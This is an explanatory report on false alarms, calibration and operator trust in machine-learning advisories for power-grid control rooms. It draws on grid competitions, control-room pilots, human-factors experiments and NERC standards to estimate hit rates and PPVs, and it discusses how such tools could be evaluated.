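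How developers prepare training data can have a similar effect to moving the threshold. Salako and colleagues added artificial severe cases because real ones were scarce. On the 30-bus grid, this raised one classifier's hit rate from 82% to 85% but lowered its PPV from 98% to 96%, which doubled the number of false alarms per true one. On a smaller grid with only 14 severe cases, the same method made the random forest worse on both measures.

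A control room comparing tools should fix the false alarm rate first. Oelhaf and colleagues did this by using validation data to choose each detector's threshold, taking the one with the fewest misses among those that kept false alarms to 0.1% of verdicts. All three learned detectors scored nearly perfectly on the usual summary measure, which averages performance over all thresholds. At the chosen thresholds, though, the best detector missed the fault in 0.007% of verdicts made during an established fault, and the worst in 1.99%, about 280 times as often.

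The false alarm rate also drifted when they applied the thresholds to new data. It exceeded the limit in 17 of 60 test runs and reached up to 1.9 times the limit. In the five-minute example, a 1.9-fold increase would lower a PPV of 50% to about 34%.

Larger changes in the grid can make a threshold useless. Manoharan set one using past data for a 1,354-bus grid and then changed how a controller operated the grid. Of the contingencies that the screen then passed as safe, 67% would have overloaded a line. Manoharan's remedy is to run full calculations on a random sample of contingencies each time and reset the threshold from the results. On the 300-bus grid, limiting overloads to 10% of the contingencies passed as safe required full calculations for 26% of the list. A 5% limit required them for 37% of the list, and a 1% limit required them for the whole list.

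These limits would give little protection against a rare danger. If only 0.1% of contingencies were dangerous, a screen that passed every contingency would meet even the 1% limit. To guard against rare dangers, a control room would have to limit the share of dangerous conditions that the tool misses.

The best threshold for the tool alone is not necessarily the best for the tool and its operators together. Designers usually set thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms, but Wickens and Colcombe cite work by Sorkin and Woods from 1985 showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. In the table above, if operators checked every alarm correctly and in time, the most sensitive setting would be the safest, and they would deal with 95% of dangerous conditions. If they could not check alarms and responded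 only as often as alarms proved true, they would deal with about 8% at that setting, 40% at a PPV of 50%, and 49% at a PPV of 70%. Raising the PPV to 90% would add almost nothing, because operators would respond to more of the alarms but the tool would miss more dangerous conditions.

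## How have learned grid advisories performed in tests?

A classifier that scores well on stored cases can still be of little use if its warnings come too late for an operator to act on them. The French transmission operator RTE and several research partners made timing part of the test in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, a 2021 competition with 100 participants. The paper on the results has the same title.

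### Alarms on a budget

Each participant submitted a software agent that ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-bus test network. An agent could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations or change the output of power stations. An "opponent" program disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. Lines tripped if they stayed overloaded too long, and the agent failed the week as soon as any customers lost power.

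An agent with low confidence in its plan could raise an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The organisers represented the operator with a number called the attention budget. Each alarm used one unit of the budget, which held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours to raise another.

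The organisers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study the problem and make a decision. They counted an alarm as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. For a week that ended in failure after a valid alarm, the published formula is

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |m − 35| / 25) × A

where m is the number of minutes from the alarm to the failure, and A is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200. A week without a failure scored 100, however many alarms the agent had raised. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

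The published results do not fit this formula. One alarm 40 minutes before a failure earned 64 points, for example, when the formula would give either 80 or 54. All nine positive scores in the results do fit a version with the fraction squared:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((m − 35) / 25)²) × A

If the organisers used that version, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area.

The table compares the two best agents. The last three rows are calculations from the published figures.

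| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Simulated days | 132 | 136 |
| Total alarms | about 83 | about 106 |
| PPV | 6–18% | 4–11% |

The winner's 16 full weeks and eight shortened ones total about 132 days, or about 83 alarms at 0.63 a day. If each of the five failures it warned of had one valid alarm, the PPV was 5 / 83, or 6%. The budget allowed at most three valid alarms per failure, so the PPV was no higher than 18%. Most of Getty's participants responded slowly to warnings with a PPV of 25%, so alarms like these might not get a quick response. But there were few of them, and spending 35 minutes on each would take an operator about 22 minutes a day on average.

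These PPVs count every alarm not followed by a failure as false, which is too harsh. An agent raised an alarm when it was unsure that it could cope, often while the opponent had a line out of service. If the agent then found a solution, or the line came back, the week continued and the alarm looked needless. Yet the grid may have had a 40% chance of failing when the alarm was raised. The problem would be worse with a real operator, because acting on a true alarm can prevent the failure that would have confirmed it, as with contingency analysis. In a simulator, the organisers could estimate the chance of failure by restarting the grid from the moment of each alarm, running it many times with different attacks, and counting how often it failed.

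The hit rates also depend on the definition of a valid alarm. The two agents had seven failures in total without a valid alarm. In six, the closest alarm came 10 minutes before the failure, which was too late to count, and in the other it came 75 minutes before. Many of the late alarms followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which gave the agent little warning. An operator who could disconnect some customers within five minutes might have found those alarms useful.

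The organisers also tested simple alarm rules on 24 monthly scenarios. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios when the agent running the grid did nothing, and in 10 when the agent took corrective action. These counts rose to 21 and 13 when the organisers added a small contingency analysis, which simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack and raised an alarm if the resulting overload was large enough. The passive agent's failures were easy to foresee because it did nothing to relieve overloads. The active agent fixed the easy overloads itself, so the remaining failures were harder to predict, and alarms about problems it later solved used up the alarm budget. If a real advisory also recommended actions, improving it might reduce failures overall but leave a larger share that it could not warn of.

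No human operators took part, and the attention budget is a poor model of the cry-wolf effect. The budget fell by one unit for each alarm, true or false, and recovered at the same rate afterwards. In the paper's account of trust, an operator loses confidence after irrelevant warnings and regains it after relevant ones, but the competition's rules left this out. Agents therefore had a reason to ration their alarms but not to protect their credibility. The organisers concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough, mainly because their alarms were not selective about time and place.

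### What changed in 2023

The 2022 competition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), focused on a changing energy mix. The 2023 competition used a larger grid, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and introduced a new kind of warning. Agents had to raise an alert when they expected they might not be able to handle a line loss in the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the winning company.

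This is closer to what contingency analysis does, and it is easier to score. In Grid2Op, the simulator used for the competition, the reward for alerts is zero except after an attack or a blackout. An attack shows whether the agent could cope, so an alert no longer counts as wrong merely because nothing happened. However, there is still no way to judge alerts about lines the opponent never attacked.

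The top three agents scored 61, 49 and 47 for their alerts. These scores do not convert into a hit rate or PPV, so they cannot show whether warnings had improved since 2021. The published totals imply that alerts counted for 25% of the result, running costs for 60% and use of renewable energy for 15%. Artelys was slightly behind the runner-up on costs and renewable energy combined, and won because of its alerts.

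The organisers also moved the agents to a more realistic simulator that the entrants had not seen. The winner's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, and retraining recovered about a third of the loss. This score left out the alerts, even though an agent's false alarms could increase much more than its ability to run the grid declines. The earlier tests of fault detectors showed that a threshold can easily drift on new data.

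### Putting a recommender in front of an operator

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a learned advisory in 2022 with only one participant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes the pilot, held in a replica of a utility control room. The tool, ACAT, used a neural network and a search procedure to recommend actions that would clear the violations found by contingency analysis. It was an early prototype, trained on a single grid with a fixed layout. After a day that included training, the participant worked through seven scenarios twice, once with ACAT and once with only the usual software and a manual of operating procedures.

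The participant avoided using ACAT in many of the scenarios where it was available and was generally slower with it, although the difference in speed was not statistically significant. In five of the seven scenarios, the participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure. Average ratings on a five-point scale in those five scenarios ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 for ACAT and from 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures.

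One main complaint was that ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name. The participant had to translate each recommendation, and working out what each one referred to took longer than solving the problem without ACAT. The other was that ACAT kept recommending cutting off customers, which is a last resort. Such a recommendation can be bad advice even if it clears the violation, and the participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. False alarms played no part in these complaints, because ACAT did not decide when to warn.

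Trust also seems to have fallen quickly. In the first scenario, the participant rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures. By the second scenario with ACAT, these ratings had dropped, and they stayed low even when the participant did better with ACAT. After the loss of a transformer in one scenario, the participant solved the problem with less disruption to the grid when ACAT was available, but took longer, ran more checks and still trusted the procedures more. This was the participant's second attempt at the scenario, so practice may explain the better solution.

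The pilot's only participant was new to the test grid and its procedures, so it would be unwise to generalise from the results. The participant also gave inexperience with ACAT as a reason for not trusting it. The pilot is more useful for identifying problems that can arise before a tool's error rate matters. Developers could fix the substation names quickly, and could change the tool to try other actions before cutting off customers, but an operator who had already stopped consulting it might not notice the improvements.

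A larger experiment in another industry had better results. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 people handling faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some used a system that combined machine learning with a model built from expert knowledge to diagnose the fault and give step-by-step procedures that changed with the state of the plant. Abbas and colleagues report that the system reduced perceived workload and improved people's grasp of the situation in the scenarios tested. The contrast with ACAT suggests that the form of the advice matters, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

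### GridOptions in the Netherlands

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed by a transmission operator. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses it to find ways to reconfigure substations so that power flows away from overloaded lines. The tool shows operators several options, with the evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes better use of operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little.

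GridOptions may or may not count as a learned advisory, because *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that it screens options with fast, conventional physics-based load-flow calculations. It covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning. Even simple reconfigurations could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%.

All of the tool's users took part in a user-experience evaluation that Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues published in 2025, and they rated the tool highly on almost every measure. Viebahn works for TenneT, and users may be generous to a tool that their own company has built with them. High ratings are also weak evidence of compliance, because people can enjoy using a tool and still reject most of its suggestions.

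Still, GridOptions avoids most of the conditions that produce a cry-wolf effect. It doesn't interrupt anyone, and its users have hours to check an option with a calculation they already trust. If one option is poor, they can pick another. These advantages would largely disappear if TenneT made the tool fast enough to advise operators during an emergency.

More tests may follow from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its evaluation plan, described on CORDIS, includes 62 performance indicators and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The most relevant measurement here would be how grid operators respond to a learned tool after it has given them false alarms, but no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this.

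### Using machine learning to remove alarms

An Australian project took the opposite approach to the competition and tried to reduce the alarms that operators already receive. CSIRO's *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (2023) reports tests on a month of recorded alarms from the country's electricity market operator. The 22 million alarms averaged about 500 a minute and peaked at about 3,500. About 77% were "chattering", meaning the same alarm repeated more than six times within a minute, usually because a status signal was flickering.

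A neural network trained to recognise chattering agreed with the six-per-minute rule 89% of the time. Labelling every alarm as chattering would have agreed 77% of the time, so the network's result is less impressive than it sounds. The network was faster, taking 145 seconds compared with 45 minutes for the rule on an ordinary computer. But the rule processed a month of alarms in those 45 minutes, so a control room could apply it as alarms arrived and avoid the network's errors.

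Another network was used to detect spikes, which are minutes with far more alarms than usual. On the test data it had 214 hits, 71 misses and one false alarm, giving a hit rate of 75% and a PPV of 99.5%, by far the highest PPV of any learned alarm in this section. However, the researchers had defined a spike by a formula applied to the same alarm counts that the network analysed, so the network was being trained to reproduce a calculation, and it still missed a quarter of the spikes. A broken sensor can also cause a spike as easily as a disturbance can, so the PPV could be much lower for events that need an operator's attention.

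The researchers tried to find out what was happening during a spike in alarms, which would have been more valuable, but they used only synthetic alarms and the results were inconclusive. None of the tests involved operators responding to the output. The aim is still sensible for anyone who wants to introduce a learned advisory, because its warnings would have to compete with hundreds of other alarms each minute.

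### What is in service now

Grid companies have mostly used machine learning for tasks where a mistake does not set off an alarm. ERCOT uses it to forecast battery charge and the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their demand. The tools forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update every hour. ERCOT was also developing a detector for abnormal market prices, most of which come from bad input data. Its existing rules had missed some problems for more than six months. One use still listed as a possibility was a tool to tell operators when the weather made large forecast errors likely.

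PJM's experience is similar. In October 2026 Khan's example of AI already at work was HyperQ, a tool developed with Google's Tapestry project. It reviews applications to connect new power stations, checking for instance whether a developer has proved its right to use the site. Khan listed outage planning, forecasting and operator training among the other areas where AI could help. Two years earlier PJM (2024) had written that AI had enormous potential but that this would not be "fully realized overnight". ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that when six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared notes in September 2024, most were still exploring what AI could do for operations.

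Forecasts are a sensible place to start because operators find out within hours, every day, how good they were. A warning system for rare dangers may give operators only a few chances a year to see it proved right. But operators who trust a load forecast have learned little about whether to trust an alarm, even if both come from the same supplier.

Hospitals have gone further, with discouraging results from one widely used warning system. The Epic Sepsis Model, supplied to hundreds of American hospitals by the medical-records company Epic, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18%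 of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and its PPV was 12%. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or about one for every 38 stays it flagged. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. A grid company would have at least as much reason to train a model on its own data, because danger on its network is probably much rarer than sepsis in a hospital. If danger were present 0.1% of the time, a model with the original sepsis model's hit rate and false alarm rate would have a PPV of about 0.2%.

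## Do confidence displays keep warnings credible?

Staff might tolerate a warning system with a PPV of 12% more easily if its few near-certain alarms looked different from the rest. Designers can label each alarm with a level, such as "possible" or "probable", or with a number, such as 70%. Either label shows roughly how far the score is past the threshold, which an on-off alarm does not.

### Alarms with more than one level

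Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarms" of this kind in 1988. Colcombe (2006) describes the experiment in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*. Participants did an easy or a hard tracking task while an automated monitor helped them decide whether a second display contained a signal. The monitor gave either an on-off alert or one of four grades, from silence through "possible signal" and "likely signal" to "urgent signal". The graded alerts made no difference to tracking, but they helped participants judge the signals when tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants, so it showed little more than that graded alerts might help.

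In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 people and the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Half of the participants had a single red alarm for faulty containers. For the other half, a second threshold divided the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings that the product was "possibly" out of range. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the graded system, 16 of these were alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 were warnings. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, and 14 of those had triggered alarms, so at most about 16 of the 52 warnings, or about 30%, could have been true.

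Half of each group could not inspect the containers. Among them, people with the single alarm responded to 67% of alerts, while people with the graded system responded to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that grading moved the cry-wolf effect from the alarms to the warnings without removing it.

They also write that grading reduced both misses and false alarms, but their response rates support only the second claim. The system's settings imply that about 15 of the 52 warnings were true. People who could not inspect a container had no way to pick out those 15, so the expected number of faulty containers they caught was

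- graded system: 0.99 × 14 + 0.31 × 15 ≈ 18.5
- single alarm: 0.67 × 29 ≈ 19.4

Needless repairs fell from roughly 26 to 13 or 14. That was a good tradeoff in the experiment, where needless repairs and misses each carried a two-point penalty, but it would be a poor one where misses do far more harm.

Grading was more clearly useful to people who could check the alerts. With the single alarm, they checked 92% of alerts and acted on almost none directly. With the graded system, they treated the warnings in exactly the same way but acted at once on 63% of the alarms. They made about 54 checks per 100 containers instead of 63, judged the containers just as well, and completed more work on the other task. However, the checks were quick and always gave the right answer. Wiczorek and Manzey cite an earlier experiment by Bustamante in which a check still left at least 12% uncertainty, and the option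 to check did not help people who had graded alarms.

Participants also said they trusted the graded system more. A false "possible" warning may not feel like an error, since participants were told only that a fault might exist. But among participants who could inspect, trust in the graded system fell during the session, while trust in the single alarm rose slightly. These participants were mostly checking amber warnings and usually found no fault.

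### How many levels are useful?

The same Berlin laboratory later compared four systems in the chemical plant, this time with no way to inspect a container. All four had a d′ of 1.7 and differed only in their thresholds. Before the main trials, the 59 participants saw how often each kind of alert had been right.

| System | PPV of each level | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Single alarm, low threshold | 43% | Answered some alarms |
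| Three levels (including silence) | 88%, 29% | Answered nearly all alarms and some warnings |
| Four levels (including silence) | 88%, 50%, 18% | Answered nearly all alarms, ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings, divided over the middle ones |
| Single alarm, high threshold | 69% | Answered all alarms |

Ten of the 14 people with the four-level system ignored at least 90% of the lowest warnings, and half treated the middle warnings like full alarms. Many had in effect turned the four levels into a single alarm with a higher threshold. People who were given a single high-threshold alarm did best. Its settings imply that it missed about eight of 30 faulty containers, while the low-threshold alarm missed about one. Yet people missed the fewest faults with the high-threshold alarm, because they followed it every time it sounded. The four-level system also beat the single low-threshold alarm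 on participants' d′, but the three-level system did not significantly beat it.

In this experiment, levels were unnecessary and a higher threshold was enough, but faults were common and nobody could check the warnings. On a grid, danger is rarer and operators can check. For the five-minute advisory in the earlier table of thresholds, danger is present in 0.1% of assessments. Its designers could keep the sensitive threshold for a "possible" level and add a stricter one for "probable".

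| Level | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | 83 | 83 | 50% |
| "Possible" | 17 | 967 | 1.7% |
| Both, as a single alarm | 100 | 1,050 | 9% |

The lower level's PPV is about a tenth that of the warnings most people in Berlin ignored. If operators ignored it too, they would miss 22 dangerous conditions a year instead of five, and the designers could have spared them 984 alerts by not showing it. Checking each alert for ten minutes would take about 27 minutes a day and find one danger for every ten hours spent. That may be worthwhile to prevent a blackout, but a busy shift seems unlikely to keep it up.

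The lower level might be better used to trigger an automatic check. If a full calculation confirmed every true alert and wrongly confirmed one false alert in 20, as assumed earlier, about 65 "possible" alerts a year would reach the operator, with a PPV of about 26%. Grading therefore helps most when people can act on upper-level alerts at once and a person or program has the time and data to check the lower-level ones. Otherwise, operators get used to ignoring the tool because of the lower-level alerts.

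### Graded alerts in the cockpit

Colcombe's own four experiments, each with 12 student pilots, are less encouraging. The first two are the tracking experiments that Wickens and Colcombe later published. In one session each pilot had an on-off alert about approaching aircraft. In another, the alert had two levels: a red signal or the word "conflict" if an aircraft would pass within three miles, and an orange signal or the word "traffic" if it would pass at three to four. Pilots had to respond to half of the "traffic" alerts. Colcombe expected them to finish what they were doing before attending to a "traffic" alert, and so do better at their other task.

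The pilots did wait, taking 2.7 to 4.5 seconds longer to respond to conflicts with the middle alert than to those with the top one. In two of the experiments they were also significantly slower than when the on-off alert signalled the same conflicts, for example 10.9 seconds against 7.4. But they did no better on their other task while they waited. Tracking error during the middle alerts was no lower. In the third experiment, where the other task was mental arithmetic with spoken flight data, accuracy was 84% during these alerts, compared with 88% during the matching on-off alerts (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance).

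Grading also did not remove the drawbacks of a low threshold. In the abstract, Colcombe attributes worse performance on the other task to the extra false alarms, but pilots tracked better when the threshold was lower. The drawback in the data was some delay in responding to conflicts, and there were signs that it occurred only with the graded alert. Pilots with the graded alert also became worse at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult. Grading helped most clearly in the arithmetic experiment with spoken data, where pilots who heard spoken alerts judged conflicts more accurately if the alerts were graded.

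Colcombe suggests that an extra level takes longer to interpret, and that it added little here because the decision was simple and pilots could always see the traffic for themselves. This qualifies the Berlin result, where people saved time because the top level let them skip a slow inspection. The pilots could judge most conflicts by looking, so grading could save them less time.

Wiczorek and Manzey also object that alerts based on the distance between aircraft are not really likelihood alarms. The orange level indicated lower severity, because the aircraft would pass less closely. On a grid, a severe warning can easily be less certain than a mild one. The "potentially harmful" label in contingency analysis reflects the size of the problem, not whether the model is right. A calculated overload of 130% may rest on a doubtful switch status, while one of 101% rests on good data. If one colour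 stands for both severity and confidence, the operator cannot tell whether an amber warning means a small problem or a doubtful one. A doubtful warning needs a check, whereas a small overload may need only watching.

### What does a stated 70% mean?

If a tool doesn't show its confidence, its users have to work out its reliability for themselves, and they may reach opposite conclusions. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students a drone simulation with an on-off threat detector whose alarms were right 70% of the time. The students could check each alarm by switching to another screen, and they learned their scores after every trial. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms they obeyed without checking rose on average from 29% to 54%. By the end, though all the students had used the same detector for the same time, about 15 obeyed more than 90% of alarms without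 checking and about 15 obeyed fewer than 10%.

A displayed probability could give everyone the same starting point if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the warnings prove true. If a calibrated advisory gives ten warnings at 70%, seven should prove true on average, and the three false ones are not evidence against it. An operator would probably count those three as mistakes if they came from an on-off alarm.

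Ten warnings are too few to show whether the 70% is right, however. If the true rate is 70%, the chance of exactly seven true warnings is

120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 27%

where 120 is the number of ways to choose which seven are true. There is a 15% chance of five or fewer. A tool whose warnings were really right only half the time would still have a 17% chance of getting seven or more. An operator who judged the tool on its first ten warnings could easily dismiss a calibrated one or trust an overconfident one (the next section takes up how long a fair test would take).

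Calibration also does not guarantee that a tool is useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conditions are dangerous. A tool that gives every condition a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help an operator decide which ones to look at. Another tool gives 100 conditions a risk of 70%, and 70 of them are dangerous. It gives the other 900 a risk of 3.3%, and 30 of them are dangerous. This tool is also calibrated, but it discriminates between dangerous and safe conditions, so an operator who looked only at the 100 high-risk conditions would find 70 of the 100 dangerous ones. A developer who reports only calibration could be describing either tool.

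A more dangerous fault is that a display can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare conditions. For example, an advisory might assign a 1% risk to 10,100 conditions, of which 101 prove dangerous. It would be perfectly calibrated overall. But if 10,000 of those assessments came from ordinary days, with 80 dangers, and 100 came from storms, with 21, the true risk would be 0.8% on ordinary days and 21% in storms. Operators who had rightly relied on the number for months would be badly misled during a storm, when it mattered most. Developers can look for this fault by measuring calibration separately for storms, unusual switching and heavy loading, although these groups will contain few cases.

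### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction attaches error margins to a model's output, and the method works even if the model is poor. Suppose a learned tool predicts how heavily an outage would load a particular line. Its developers take 999 past cases that they did not use for training, compare the tool's predictions with full calculations, and sort the errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is six percentage points, the tool puts a margin of six points on either side of each new prediction. A predicted loading of 92% then appears on the display as 86% to 98%.

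The reasoning behind this is simple. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking that includes it. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, which means that the true loading is inside the interval. More generally, for n past cases and an accepted error share α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

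k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the guarantee is

P(true value is inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

A poor model has to give wide intervals to meet the guarantee. If the margin were 30 points, the display would show 62% to 122%, which reflects the model's uncertainty but doesn't help operators decide whether to act.

The condition that the new case is like the old ones is formally called exchangeability, and it means that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Grid data violate it in several ways. Successive five-minute assessments resemble each other much more than they resemble last winter's. A new line or generator makes old cases a poor guide, and a change in how people run the grid can do the same. Manoharan's screen used a threshold set on past data, and after a controller changed its behaviour, most of the cases the screen passed as safe were overloaded. Some versions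 of the method widen the intervals after each error and narrow them after each success. This can restore the average coverage over a long period, but only after the operators have seen the errors.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% guarantee is only an average over all cases, so a tool that never raised an alarm would satisfy it when danger is rare. The guarantee does not apply to alerts alone. Predictions that set off an alarm are a selected group, and if an operator sees only those, far more than 5% of the intervals may be wrong.

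Developers can partly solve this by calibrating on dangerous cases alone, which lets them guarantee what share of dangers the tool will catch. By the formula for k, they need at least 19 dangerous cases to promise a 95% hit rate and at least 99 to promise 99%. The five-minute advisory would assess dangerous conditions about 105 times a year. But a two-hour danger accounts for 24 assessments in a row, so those 105 might come from only a handful of separate events, which would be much weaker evidence for the guarantee than 105 separate events.

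### When the inputs are unfamiliar

In 2024 NERC advised the industry to have machine-learning tools warn operators when the tools' inputs differ from the training data, and to be wary of confidence intervals that assume no such difference. The warning is useful alongside an interval computed from past errors, because such an interval measures how wrong the model has been in familiar conditions and can stay narrow in conditions where nobody has measured the model's errors.

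The simplest warning checks whether each input lies within its range in the training data. This would catch a record load but not a new combination of familiar values. If the training data include cases with line A out and cases with line B out, a range check will pass a case with both out, even though the flows may be unlike anything in the data. Checking the distance to the nearest training case works better but produces more warnings. In the Slovenian test described earlier, the tool found no comparable case for at least one contingency in 40% of the real conditions. Operators who received a notice that often would soon stop reading it.

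The state estimator has long produced warnings about its own results, and they make a useful comparison. It estimates the grid condition that best fits all the measurements, then compares each measurement with the value this condition implies. The difference is the residual. If a meter with a typical error of 5 megawatts reads 300 and the solution implies 340, the residual is eight times the typical error, and either the meter or the model is probably wrong. Sometimes the program finds no solution, and a non-convergence alarm alerts the operator that there is no current result.

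On the day of the 2003 blackout, a large residual correctly led MISO's analyst to a line with the wrong status. But residuals reveal only disagreement among the data. If a single meter is the only source for some quantity, the solution will fit its reading perfectly, however wrong that reading is.

A neural network usually has neither safeguard. It produces an answer for any set of numbers of the right length, including stale or impossible ones, and it has no equivalent of failing to converge. An advisory that takes its inputs from the state estimator could at least pass on the estimator's warnings by marking its output as doubtful whenever the residuals are high or the last solution is old. This would take little effort and would catch some of the failures that a confidence figure learned from clean data would miss.

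### Who has to see the quality of an analysis?

NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) lists the signs a control room can monitor. For the state estimator, these include the number of iterations, the time since the last solution, abnormal voltages and mismatches between the power flowing into and out of a bus. For contingency analysis, they include the number of cases the program could not solve. The guidance suggests combining such measures into one index, perhaps with a traffic-light display, that gives a lesser warning when its value is more than two standard deviations from normal and a severe warning when it is more than three.

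These warnings can also be false alarms. If the index were normally distributed and runs were independent, an estimator that ran every five minutes with nothing wrong would produce a value more than two standard deviations above the mean about 6.6 times a day, and more than three about once every two and a half days. The guidance recommends reviewing the index periodically to reduce false positives.

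Two NERC standards, TOP-010 for transmission operators and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators, make some of this compulsory. Each organisation must have criteria for the quality of its real-time analysis, a way to indicate that quality, and actions to deal with problems. The people on shift need not see the indication, since each organisation decides who does. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, the text of IRO-018, requires coordinators to indicate the quality of their data "to the System Operator" but names no recipient for the quality of the analysis. The 2019 guidance confirms that the omission is deliberate, because support engineers sometimes monitor the results instead.

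An earlier draft included a separate requirement to show operators both. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015) records why the drafting team removed it. Some companies feared that the indications could distract operators from the state of the grid, and others feared that proving compliance for every data point would be a burden. The fear of distraction is reasonable, given how many alarms operators already receive. But if only an engineer sees that contingency analysis has left 200 cases unsolved, the operator may mistake a short list of violations for a sign that the grid is secure. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators were unaware that the alarm server had failed, even though the company's support staff knew.

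A rule now requires coordinators and transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies the people on shift when the alarm processor fails, as FirstEnergy's did. The drafting team specified that the monitor must not fail along with the processor. If a machine-learning advisory stopped updating, its last confidence figure would stay on display and operators would see no sign of trouble, as with FirstEnergy's alarm screen, unless the advisory also showed when it had last run and on what data.

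## How long a track record would an advisory need?

Ten warnings labelled 70% are too few for an operator to tell whether the label is right, but a control room that records outcomes across all its shifts will eventually have enough. It could measure an advisory's false alarm rate within weeks, but measuring the hit rate might take years because dangerous conditions are much rarer than safe ones.

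### What to write down

A usable record has an entry for every assessment, including those that raised no alarm. Each entry needs the time, the state of the grid, and the tool's version, input data and output. If the tool raised an alarm, the entry also needs to include what the operator did and when. Someone later adds a judgement of whether the condition was dangerous.

Few utilities seem ready to do this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Records of the cases where a system raised no alert are the easiest to lose. A Utility Dive article on cybersecurity monitoring describes a hypothetical machine-learning filter that cuts 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts, and raises the question of how a utility would justify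 dismissing the other 9,500.

Counting misses requires checking the periods when the advisory gave no warning, and a small sample of these silences is not enough. At its most sensitive setting, the five-minute advisory described earlier misses about five dangerous conditions a year among some 104,000 silences, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing a miss. A computer therefore has to check all the silences. Contingency analysis already does most of the calculations needed for overloads, and checks for instability could run overnight.

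The control room should also fix its definition of danger before the trial starts, and whoever judges borderline cases should not know whether the tool raised an alarm. Otherwise a supplier can count a nuisance alarm as a hit while the operators count it as false.

### Judging a warning after the operator has acted

Suppose an advisory warns at 14:00 that a line will exceed its limit by 14:40. At 14:10 the operator has a power station reduce its output, and the line peaks at 91% of its limit. As in the 2021 competition, the absence of trouble does not show that the warning was wrong.

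Engineers can settle many such cases with a simulator. They load the saved conditions from 14:00, leave out the operator's action, apply the changes in demand and wind that actually followed, and calculate how heavily loaded the line would have been. If the load reaches 104%, the warning counts as true. This doesn't work for a forecast that a line will trip within the hour, because engineers can't simulate whether a branch would have touched the wire.

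Errors in the model also affect the simulation. If the same wrong switch position or line rating is in both the advisory's data and the simulator's, the replay will confirm any false warning it causes. Engineers should use corrected data where they have it, but they still have to guess what neighbouring operators and power stations would have done if the operator had not acted.

Engineers can partly test the 104% estimate by replaying the same afternoon with the action included. If the simulated peak is close to the measured 91%, they have some reason to believe the estimate. If it is 99%, the model's eight-point error is larger than the four-point overload it predicted, and they should record the case as unresolved. Unresolved cases widen the range of possible PPVs. If engineers judge 14 of 24 alarms true and six false but cannot resolve the other four, the PPV is 70% among the resolved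 alarms but could be from 58% to 75% overall.

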